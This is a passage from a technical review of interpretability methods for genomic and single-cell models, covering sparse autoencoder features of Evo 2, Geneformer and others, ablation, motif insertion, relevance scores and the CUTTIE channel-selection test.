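A feature has a value at every position, so its values along a sequence form a new feature map. Researchers usually draw this map as a track beneath a genome's known genes and other annotations. To name the feature, they look for an annotation that coincides with its peaks, or search the DNA under the peaks for a motif.

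The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score. Precision *P* is the share of the feature's active positions that fall inside the annotation, recall *R* is the share of annotated positions where the feature is active, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a feature is active at 100 positions, and 80 of these are among the 200 positions in a motif's known sites, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.53. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports features of HyenaDNA that match single bases and binding sites from JASPAR. Precision for the binding sites was relatively high, but recall varied.

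With thousands of features, the best match to any annotation will look good partly by luck. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a particle physics study, addresses this by picking candidate features on one set of data and testing them again on another. It then checks that each candidate follows the intended concept instead of a correlated nuisance variable. Only the candidates that pass go on to an intervention, where their effect has to exceed that of matched control features.

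### Evo 2

The best-known genomic SAE is for Evo 2, a language model that predicts the next base in a DNA sequence. The interpretability company Goodfire built it with the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, and described the work in *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025). They trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of the 32-layer version, using an even mix of prokaryotic and eukaryotic DNA. They tried several layers and chose this one because its features looked the most interesting on first inspection.

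Some features activate on protein-coding DNA, and others on the genes for transfer and ribosomal RNA, which help cells make proteins. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the model's paper in *Nature*, also lists features for transcription factor binding sites and for the boundaries between exons, which cells keep when they process a gene's RNA, and introns, which they cut out. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets readers browse features, ranked by F1 score, across 100 bacterial genomes.

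The most surprising features follow α-helices and β-sheets, which are folds in the protein that a gene encodes, even though Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. When Goodfire laid these features over a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, they lined up with the folds. However, helices favour certain amino acids, and therefore certain three-base codons, so the match could come partly from local sequence composition.

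In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested feature 19746, which responds to prophages, viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome. Across 80 genomes with 386 verified prophages, the feature had clean peaks in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. They then smoothed the signal, merged it into regions and scored the regions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The feature scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool.

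That is a strong result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages, although the published examples make the feature look more reliable than it is. Some of the regions counted as errors may be real prophages, because the list of verified prophages is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 other regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely prophages. But 191 of the 305 had only weak signs of a phage, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be phages.

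*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, compared Evo 2's SAE features with its raw activations on 55 tests based on human annotations. The features were easier to interpret in 42 tests, and in 26 of those the F1 score was above 0.7. Features from intermediate layers did particularly well, so layer 26 may not be the best place to look. An SAE also offers more candidates for each annotation than the raw layer does, which alone could explain part of its advantage.

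### Borzoi and EpiBERT

Borzoi predicts experimental profiles from DNA, and its convolutional layers have channels like those described in the first sections. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies TopK SAEs to the early convolutional layers. The SAE features correspond to motifs of transcription factors and RNA-binding proteins, and to transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome. Motif-discovery software linked features to known binding sites through hundreds of significant position weight matrices.

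In principle, an SAE could combine the motif fragments that Koo and Eddy found scattered across many filters, because it takes all of a layer's channels as input. Matches between SAE features and database motifs have the same weakness as matches for ordinary filters.

EpiBERT is a transformer that reads DNA together with an ATAC-seq measurement of its accessibility. Two ICML 2026 workshop entries, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* and *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, share a method and results and appear to describe one study. To test whether EpiBERT represents the difference between lab-grown cell lines and tissue taken from a body, the researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs on data from six matched conditions covering blood, liver and lymph. They used a t-statistic to find features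 whose activity differed between cell lines and tissue, and found 57 in an early layer and 215 in a late one.

Ablating these features had a large effect, a difference of 1.79 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The researchers also tried steering, which means adding to the activations to push the predictions in a chosen direction. This closed 11.2% of the gap between the predictions for cell lines and tissue, about 4.5 times as much as steering in a random direction.

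The evidence that the model uses these features is better than for Borzoi, but their biological meaning is less certain. Laboratories may have prepared cell-line and tissue samples differently, and EpiBERT receives the measurements as input, so a feature could reflect differences in preparation. The DNA linked to the features contained motifs of transcription factors that define each tissue, such as HNF4A and FOXA2 for liver. Those factors distinguish liver from blood, but the features were selected for distinguishing cell lines from tissue. The result would still make sense if cell lines had lost part of their tissue's identity.

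### False motif labels

A feature that responds only to GC content can be convincingly mislabelled as a motif detector. For a motif of ten bases, all G or C, each required base has a probability of 0.3 in random DNA with 60% GC content and 0.2 in random DNA with 40%. The motif is therefore 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times more common in the GC-rich DNA. The feature will be active around most copies of the motif, and a comparison with ordinary background DNA will suggest that it detects the motif.

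Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, trained top-k SAEs on the activations of Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and compared the features with position weight matrices. GC content and repetitive DNA confounded the comparison, producing hundreds of spurious transcription factor features. Ali's corrected protocol compares sequences with similar composition and separates binding from the presence of a motif.

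"Similar composition" can be defined in different ways. Han and Kim note that guidelines recommend a GC-matched background without specifying a rule. Their own rule sorts the bound sequences into bins 0.02 wide by GC share, then draws other genomic sequences until every bin is equally full. This does not account for repeats or the frequencies of short sequences, which seemed to drive the SP1 and TBP models in the previous section.

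Ali then ablated individual features while the model was running and measured how much its predictions changed. The test covered 15 features for each of three factors (CTCF, GATA1 and REST) in each of the two models. Between 7 and 14 of the 15 features passed in each case. Features chosen at random or with scrambled binding labels gave no detectable signal.

Scrambling the labels is a good control because it repeats the whole selection procedure without the biological signal. Random features are a weaker control because many may be inactive at the tested sites, where setting them to zero changes nothing. Control features that are active as often as the selected ones would make a stricter comparison.

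The test does not support Ali's conclusion that the models use these features to represent binding in particular cell types. Both models read only DNA, so their activations for a given sequence are the same whichever cell it comes from. The models can represent the surrounding sequence that tends to distinguish bound copies of a motif from unbound ones, but not the cell type itself. Also, the ablation measured the models' predictions about the DNA sequence, not binding.

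Other work on Nucleotide Transformer has had mixed results. *Hidden State Genomics* reports SAEs on all 24 layers of one version. The feature labels, based on correlation with regulatory data, were inconsistent from layer to layer and not enough to support causal claims. *Decode-gLM* reports features for more than 100 kinds of annotation. One responds to an enhancer from cytomegalovirus, a virus that infects humans, although the training data were supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced this unexpected feature to contamination in the reference databases, so it helped reveal a problem with the training data.

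### Genes instead of bases

Geneformer and scGPT take gene activity in a single cell as input instead of DNA, with each position representing one gene. Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on all 18 layers of Geneformer and all 12 of scGPT. In Geneformer, each layer has 1,152 dimensions and each SAE has 4,608 features.

Kendiukhov labelled features by testing whether the 20 genes that activated each one most on average were over-represented in any gene set from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. This gave at least one significant label to 52.4% of the features in Geneformer and 31.0% in scGPT. For example, the top genes of one first-layer feature include *CDK1* and *CDC20*, which control cell division.

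The paper overstates the compression in Geneformer, which it describes as more than 70 times. It gets this figure by dividing the 82,525 features from all 18 layers by the 1,152 dimensions of a single layer. Within each layer, the ratio of features to dimensions is 4, which Kendiukhov fixed before training.

Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer's layer 11, setting each to zero in 200 cells, and compared the change in the output at genes that fit the feature's label with the change at all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and for one feature it was 114.5. In scGPT the median was 0.98 and no feature had a ratio above 2. Kendiukhov had not kept the measured expression values for scGPT and gave every gene a value of 1 instead, which probably weakened the effect.

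Geneformer's ratio is partly a result of how the features were labelled. Each feature's label comes from the genes where it is most active, and ablating the feature changes the activations most at those same genes. The ratio would therefore tend to be above 1 even if the model did not use what the label describes.

The most demanding test used measurements on living cells from an earlier experiment, which had used CRISPRi to turn down 100 genes, one at a time. Of these genes, 48 were transcription factors. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells per gene through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors did the responding features match the genes the factor is known to regulate.

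Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which gene controls which, and that this limitation comes from the model rather than the SAE. The evidence for the second conclusion is a repeat of the test with SAEs trained on a mixture of tissues. Five of the 48 factors showed a specific response at the same layer, but none of them were among the three that had done so in the original test.

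This makes a shortage of varied cells an unlikely explanation, but the repeat used the same labelling approach and the same database of known targets, which covers only a fraction of the real ones. In the first test, fewer than three features responded per gene on average, which is few for an enrichment test. The test also assumes that turning down a factor changed the activity of its listed targets in those cells. If it didn't, no feature could pass, regardless of what the model had learned.

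A clear pathway label, even with a selective effect under ablation, is therefore little reason to think that a feature represents a regulatory mechanism. The result is weaker evidence that Geneformer itself doesn't represent regulation, since it could do so in a form that these SAEs don't separate. Two other findings do suggest that the limitation is in the model. An earlier study by Kendiukhov found that attention weights in both models also reflected genes being active together. In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), the predicted direction of change in individual genes agreed with CRISPRi data only 56.4% of the time.

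The companion paper ablates one feature and records which features change in later layers. In the main Geneformer experiment, 80.1% of the 52,116 links had a negative sign, meaning that removing the earlier feature lowered the later one. The paper calls these links inhibitory, which is misleading because the earlier feature had been supporting the later one. The number of links may also be inflated. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that in 74–89% of cases on five public pairs of SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which later features the top-k rule selected. Features that entered or left the selection made up most of the measured change. Some of Kendiukhov's links could also come from features already close to the cutoff.

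*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found biological and technical signals in the features of Geneformer, scGPT and a third model. Intervening on the features reduced unwanted technical effects in the output. This practical use does not require the models to encode how genes regulate each other.

### Active features and influential features

Nearly all the labels above describe the inputs that activate a feature. Whether the feature affects the output is a separate matter, as a short calculation shows. Let *z* be the feature's value at one position, *d* its direction in the decoder, and *g* the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. Removing the feature changes the output by roughly

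−*z* (*d* · *g*).

However large *z* is, the change is close to zero if the later layers are insensitive to the direction *d*.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics based only on activations and outputs generally can't determine this effect, because ordinary inputs never move the activations in some directions and so provide no evidence of how the network responds there. They then tested four combinations of language model and SAE. Where ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation, got the sign right in only 17–35%. This is worse than chance, probably because the probe uses only the last position and predicts no change for features inactive there.

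One example from Guo and colleagues uses the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first on an activation-based score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it shows that the score can be a poor guide to a feature's effect on the output, but not how often this happens.

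Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, calculated an input score and an output score for 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 language models. For each feature, they listed the 20 words or word pieces that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are on this list, and the output score measures how much more likely amplifying the feature makes the listed words. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

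The scores don't transfer directly to Evo 2, because a list of the bases a feature favours reveals almost nothing about its meaning. The pattern across layers may still matter. Researchers named Evo 2's features at layer 26 of 32 by what activates them, but in the last third of Gemma's layers, features were better described by what they promote.

An intervention doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), and about as well on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Ali's random features come from a trained SAE, so they don't show whether a partly random SAE would perform as well on genomic models. Repeating Ali's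 ablations with a partly random SAE would test this.

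## Testing whether the model uses a feature it detects

A channel affects a prediction only through the layers that come after it. Suppose the last layer of a small network calculates its score as 3*h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0 · *h*₃, and a sequence produces these activations:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Weight | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | −2 | 0 |

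Channel 3 responds most strongly, and its logo may match a JASPAR motif perfectly, but removing the channel leaves the score at 1. In a deeper network, a channel can also have no effect because a later ReLU zeroes the sum it contributes to, or because another channel already supplies the same evidence.

A channel may also matter for one output and not for another. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines four channels of an image classifier that all respond to buttons or keys. A photograph of a remote control activated all four. Two channels for round buttons counted towards the class "remote control", and one for keyboard keys counted against it. The fourth, channel 446, contributed nothing to that class, although it is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

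### Neutralising a channel

The most direct test is ablation, which Ali and Kendiukhov applied to sparse autoencoder features. Kelley and colleagues used it on the first-layer filters of Basset. They replaced a filter's output at every position with its average over the test set, so that it no longer carried any information about the sequence. They then recorded the change in predicted accessibility, Δ(*c*), for each cell type *c*, and defined the filter's influence as

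Σ Δ(*c*)²,

where the sum runs over the 164 cell types. Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling out, but it also hides which of them occurred. The separate values of Δ(*c*) are more informative. When Kelley and colleagues grouped the filters by these values, one group matched TP63, GRHL1 and KLF factors, which help epithelial tissue develop, and affected the predictions for a variety of epithelial cells.

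The DeepFun paper, *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, later neutralised filters in the same way. A layer of 300 filters requires running the test sequences through the network 300 extra times. *ExplaiNN* calls this computationally intensive and instead measures each unit's importance by its weight in the final sum.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the channel's output. Setting the output to zero has the same effect as removing every copy of the pattern, which may be very unusual for a channel that is normally active. Replacing it with its average is less extreme, but this produces a completely flat feature map, which real DNA hardly ever does.

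Pooling makes the average even less typical. In random DNA, the GTG filter from the first section outputs 1 at one position in 64 and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.016. Max-pooling with a window of 3, as in Basset's first layer, normally raises the average to 0.046, because one match anywhere in the window sets its output to 1. A map replaced by its average stays at 0.016, so the next layer receives about a third of its usual input from this filter. Part of the measured influence may therefore come from the unusual input, much as masking bases with N distorted the deletion curves for CTCF. Replacing the map with one from a randomly chosen sequence would keep its peaks realistic, but it might still combine with the other channels' maps in a way that no DNA sequence produces.

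### When other channels compensate

Ablation can also miss channels that the network uses. Suppose two channels detect the same motif and the next layer takes the larger of their outputs. If both outputs are 1, silencing either channel leaves the result at 1, and silencing both lowers it to 0. Testing the channels one at a time would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the motif.

This could easily happen in Basset, which has twelve CTCF filters and four AP-1 filters. The influence of a single filter is therefore an unreliable guide to a motif's importance, just as Koo and Eddy found that the number of filters is. Testing groups of filters would help, but 300 filters form 44,850 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

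Achtibat and colleagues studied a network that recognised a photograph of a safe partly by a watermark across the middle of the image. They set the 20 channels most relevant in the watermarked region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The channels contributed to the prediction but were not decisive, so the researchers concluded that the network could also recognise the safe by legitimate features.

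That is plausible, but other channels may have responded to the watermark as well. Removing the watermark from the photograph would have removed its effect on every channel. They also found that one of the watermark channels, 361, helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. Deleting it permanently could therefore harm predictions unrelated to watermarks.

A small effect from silencing one channel is weak evidence that the network ignores the pattern. A large effect is better evidence that the network depends on the channel, provided the effect isn't caused by the artificial state that silencing creates.

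### Inserting a motif into many sequences

Researchers can avoid creating feature maps that no DNA sequence could produce by changing the input sequence instead of the channel. Kelley and colleagues inserted known motifs into the centre of many sequences and measured how much Basset's predictions changed. This tests the effect of the whole motif, even if several filters detect it together.

Inserting the AP-1 motif, TGASTCA, raised most predictions, but by varying amounts, and the motif alone was not enough for high predicted accessibility. In one type of fibroblast, sequences with the full motif had an average prediction of 0.49. The average fell to 0.25 when the base before the motif was T, and to 0.10 when the base after it was also A. Long runs of A or T nearby also lowered the prediction, while a weaker copy of the AP-1 motif raised it.

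Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, turned such experiments into a general method. The importance of a pattern *φ* is the average change it causes in the prediction *f* across *N* background sequences:

*I*(*φ*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*ₙ with *φ* inserted) − *f*(*x*ₙ)].

Each sequence serves as its own control. Averaging over many backgrounds prevents a chance feature of one sequence from determining the result. Unlike attribution maps, the method doesn't assume that a motif's effect is the sum of its bases' effects.

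They tested it on ResidualBind, a convolutional network that predicts how strongly proteins bind RNA. RNA is the working copy that cells make of DNA, with U in place of T. They trained a separate network on each of 244 laboratory experiments. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible 6-base pattern into 1,000 background sequences, each 41 bases long. UGCAUG, the protein's known motif, had the largest effect. The effects of single changes to this motif correlated significantly with laboratory measurements of binding strength.

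Inserting one, two and three copies of the motif showed that their effects add up, unless two copies are so close together that two proteins would get in each other's way. AGAAUG, which differs from the motif at two positions, also had an additive effect. This explained why some sequences with several weak copies but no perfect motif had high predictions.

The method also exposed a likely artefact. In attribution maps, G and C near the end of the RNA had appeared to raise the predictions. Koo and colleagues placed the best motif in the centre of each sequence and added GCGCGC at either the beginning or the end. Adding it at the end increased the predicted binding in nearly all the experiments. The researchers don't know the cause, but many steps of the laboratory procedure could produce such a bias. The networks use this feature, but it may have little to do with how the proteins bind RNA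 in cells.

### Removal and insertion can disagree

Nagai and colleagues explain that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for a prediction, while inserting it into randomised sequences tests whether it is sufficient. The difference matters whenever motifs interact. The table shows how a network's output changes under the two rules used earlier to compare attribution methods.

| Change to the sequence | Either motif is enough | Both are needed |
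|---|---|---|
| Remove one motif when both are present | 0 | −1 |
| Insert one motif when neither is present | 1 | 0 |
| Insert both when neither is present | 1 | 1 |

Removal misses the motifs in the first case and insertion misses them in the second. A researcher who inserts one motif at a time could therefore overlook a pair that the network uses only together.

The missing context can also be RNA structure. The protein VTS1 binds a motif in the loop of an RNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself. Koo and colleagues designed sequences to fold into hairpins and inserted the motif GCUGGC into either the loop or the paired stem. ResidualBind predicted stronger binding for the loop than for the stem or for random RNA, although it had received no information about folding. Using only random backgrounds would have underestimated the motif's effect in the loop, where it matters most.

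The choice of background can therefore affect the result. Koo and colleagues tried seven kinds, including shuffled sequences, sequences drawn from the average base frequencies at each position, and real sequences with different levels of binding. They got consistent results, but point out that their data were unusually favourable because the laboratory had designed the RNA to be diverse. For ChIP-seq, they suggest using the negative examples from the training data. *TSPTFBS 2.0* applied this approach to binding sites in plants, inserting each motif at five positions in 1,000 negative sequences. It averaged the results over these positions, which would hide a motif that works only in one part of the sequence.

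A background sequence that already scores highly can also hide a motif's effect. Han and Kim's TBP model scored random DNA so highly that inserting a TBP motif there could raise the average score by at most 0.017, even if the model relied heavily on the motif in real DNA. Nagai and colleagues add that such experiments depend on the model behaving reliably on sequences unlike its training data, which nobody can guarantee.

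Inserting a motif also doesn't identify the channel responsible. A large effect for AP-1 shows that the network responds to the motif, but not that it does so through the filter whose logo looks like AP-1.

### Statistical tests and the problem of selection

If researchers pick the most promising of hundreds of motifs and then test them on the same data, the P-values will be too small. In *Neural Networks beyond explainability*, Villié, Veber and colleagues correct for this in networks with one convolutional layer. Their method, SEISM, simulates outcomes with no real association, keeps only those that would have led to the same selection of motifs, and compares the observed association with the associations in those simulated outcomes.

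SEISM tests whether a motif is associated with the measured outcome. In a deeper network, this association doesn't establish that later layers use the channel. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a test that can account for whether the channel is used. It works with two kinds of score. A channel's activation score is its highest activation anywhere in the sequence, which describes what the channel detects. Its relevance score describes how much the channel contributes to a particular output.

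CUTTIE takes its relevance scores from the method of Achtibat and colleagues. Starting from the output, the method divides the prediction among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer. If unit *i* has activation *a*(*i*) and is connected to unit *j* by weight *w*(*i*, *j*), it receives

*R*(*i* ← *j*) = *R*(*j*) · *a*(*i*) · *w*(*i*, *j*) / *z*(*j*),

where *R*(*j*) is the relevance of unit *j* and *z*(*j*) is its total input. In the opening example, the three channels get relevance scores of 3, −2 and 0.

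Relevance can also help select more informative images. The images that most strongly activated the watermark channels suggested that they detect white strokes, but the images with the highest relevance showed that the network mainly used them for written characters. In a user study, people judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With relevance-based explanations, they were right in 89.1% of cases where it had and 72.6% of cases where it hadn't. With integrated gradients, they did about as well as guessing (53.7% and 49.7%).

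Like ablation, relevance scores can miss features the network uses when either of two is enough. For example, the rule that either motif is enough can be computed as ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1). If both channels are 1, each receives a relevance of 1 through the first unit and −1 through the second, for a total of 0, even though the prediction depends on at least one of them being active.

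### Testing a tree of channels

For each group of channels, CUTTIE tests whether their scores contain information about the measured responses that the rest of the layer lacks. It predicts both the response *Y* and a channel's score *S* from the scores of all channels outside the group. It then multiplies the two prediction errors for every sequence:

*T* = (*Y* − *Ŷ*)(*S* − *Ŝ*).

If the channel adds nothing, the average of *T* should be close to zero. A group passes the test if this average is far enough from zero for at least one of its channels and one of the responses.

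Testing single channels this way fails when two of them are nearly identical, because each can be predicted from the other. CUTTIE therefore first arranges a layer's channels in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, groups of channels with strongly correlated scores in the branches, and single channels at the bottom. The test starts at the top and continues into a branch only if the group above it has passed.

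The cutoff is stricter for smaller groups. In a layer of *M* channels, a group of size *m* needs a P-value of at most 0.05 · *m*/*M*. With 32 channels, this is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight and 0.0016 for a single channel. Together, these rules keep the chance of any false selection in the layer at 5% or less. A false selection can happen only if one of the uppermost uninformative groups passes by mistake. These groups don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most *M* and their cutoffs to at most 0.05.

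The guarantee requires accurate P-values and a tree built from separate data. If the model has several outputs, such as cell types, CUTTIE also arranges the outputs in a tree to find which of them a channel helps distinguish.

### Four groups of eight channels

To check the method against known answers, its developers generated random 512-base sequences and planted 32 eight-base motifs, each in about 30% of the sequences. They built the network by hand, with one filter matching each motif exactly, and chose which motifs affected the four simulated responses and which channels affected the network's outputs.

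| Channels | Motif affects the responses | Network uses the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8, real and used | yes | yes |
| 9–16, real but unused | yes | no |
| 17–24, shortcuts | no | yes |
| 25–32, neither | no | no |

The test should select channels 1–16 with activation scores and channels 1–8 with relevance scores. Over 200 repetitions of each setting, its rate of false selections stayed close to 5%. It found nearly all the right channels with at least 2,000 sequences, half of which were used to build the tree. It needed more data when the filters were imperfect.

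For comparison, the developers ranked the channels by average relevance score and took as many from the top as there were correct channels. This picked at least one wrong channel in almost every run and found only about half of the correct ones, however many sequences were available. In one run, the top eight included five shortcuts. Their pictures were as clean as those of the correct channels because each filter detected its motif perfectly. In the same run, CUTTIE selected exactly the correct channels, 1–8.

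The simulation made ranking look worse than it might be in practice. All 16 channels in use had equal weights and equally common motifs, so ranking by relevance amounted to choosing eight of them at random, with a 1 in 12,870 chance of choosing the right eight. In a trained network, more informative channels might well have larger weights.

The network did use all eight of the channels that the relevance ranking picked. The shortcut channels change its output just as much as the real ones, so a faithful explanation has to include them. They are "wrong" here because they carry no information about the measured responses. With relevance scores, CUTTIE is meant to select channels that are both used and informative about those responses, so it excludes such shortcuts by design.

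### Redundant channels and stand-ins

In the first of two further simulations of correlated motifs, the developers made four pairs of real channels nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.9 between the motifs in each pair. CUTTIE located almost every pair even in the smallest datasets, while a test of single channels needed at least 2,000 sequences. CUTTIE needed 2,000 sequences with activation scores, and 4,000 with relevance scores, to reliably tell the two members of a pair apart. The same tree could be useful for ablation, because silencing a whole branch would remove channels that might otherwise compensate for one another.

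In the second simulation, some shortcut motifs had a correlation of 0.5 with real ones. A test that ignored the other channels nearly always selected some of these shortcuts. CUTTIE avoided the ones whose real partners were also in use. But with relevance scores and enough data, it selected shortcuts 21–24, whose partners, channels 9–12, were real but unused. Unused channels have no relevance, so CUTTIE dropped them before testing, which left the shortcuts as the best available source of the same information. The paper counts these selections as correct because the shortcut channels carry information that the other used channels lack, although their motifs have no effect on the responses.

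The same would probably happen in the hypothetical liver example from the first section, because GC content also predicts binding in new data from the same genome. CUTTIE would likely select the GC channel as a stand-in for K's motif.

### The zebrafish network

The developers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts ATAC-seq accessibility in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo from 512 bases of DNA. They used relevance scores and 18,000 sequences from two held-out chromosomes, the 1,500 most specific to each cell type. The test selected 112 of the 352 channels in the five convolutional layers, with a stated chance of at most 2.5% of selecting even one channel falsely.

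Most of the selected first-layer channels were specific to one cell type, while those in the second to fourth layers were often shared by several related types. The developers drew attribution maps restricted to each selected channel, extracted motifs with TF-MoDISco and compared them with those in JASPAR. Many matches were biologically plausible, such as SOX motifs in neural cells, GATA2 in the endoderm (the tissue that forms the gut) and TP73 in the epidermis.

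These matches would be stronger evidence for the selection if the other 240 channels had fewer of them, but the CUTTIE paper does not report that comparison. It also does not report ablating the selected channels to confirm that the predictions depend on them. The relevance scores were exact in the simulation, where a single weighted sum followed the tested layer, but most of the zebrafish channels are followed by further non-linear layers.

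The error limit is also slightly less reliable than it looks, because the developers had used the same two chromosomes to choose which saved version of the network to keep, so the test data weren't fully independent of training. It covers only the selection of channels, not the motifs assigned to them afterwards.

The developers stress that selecting a channel doesn't show that its motif drives accessibility. The channel may stand in for another channel that the network doesn't use, or the motif may tend to occur alongside some property of the genomic region outside the input that affects accessibility. The P-value also doesn't measure effect size. With thousands of sequences, even a slight contribution can be statistically significant, so finding out how much the motif changes the predictions would still require inserting it.

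The 240 unselected channels may still be informative, and the network may still use them. The test may have had too little data to detect them, and it misses relationships that leave the two prediction errors uncorrelated. It also measured only differences between cell types, after subtracting the average across all 12. It would therefore not have selected a channel that raised accessibility equally in every cell type, however strongly the network relied on it.
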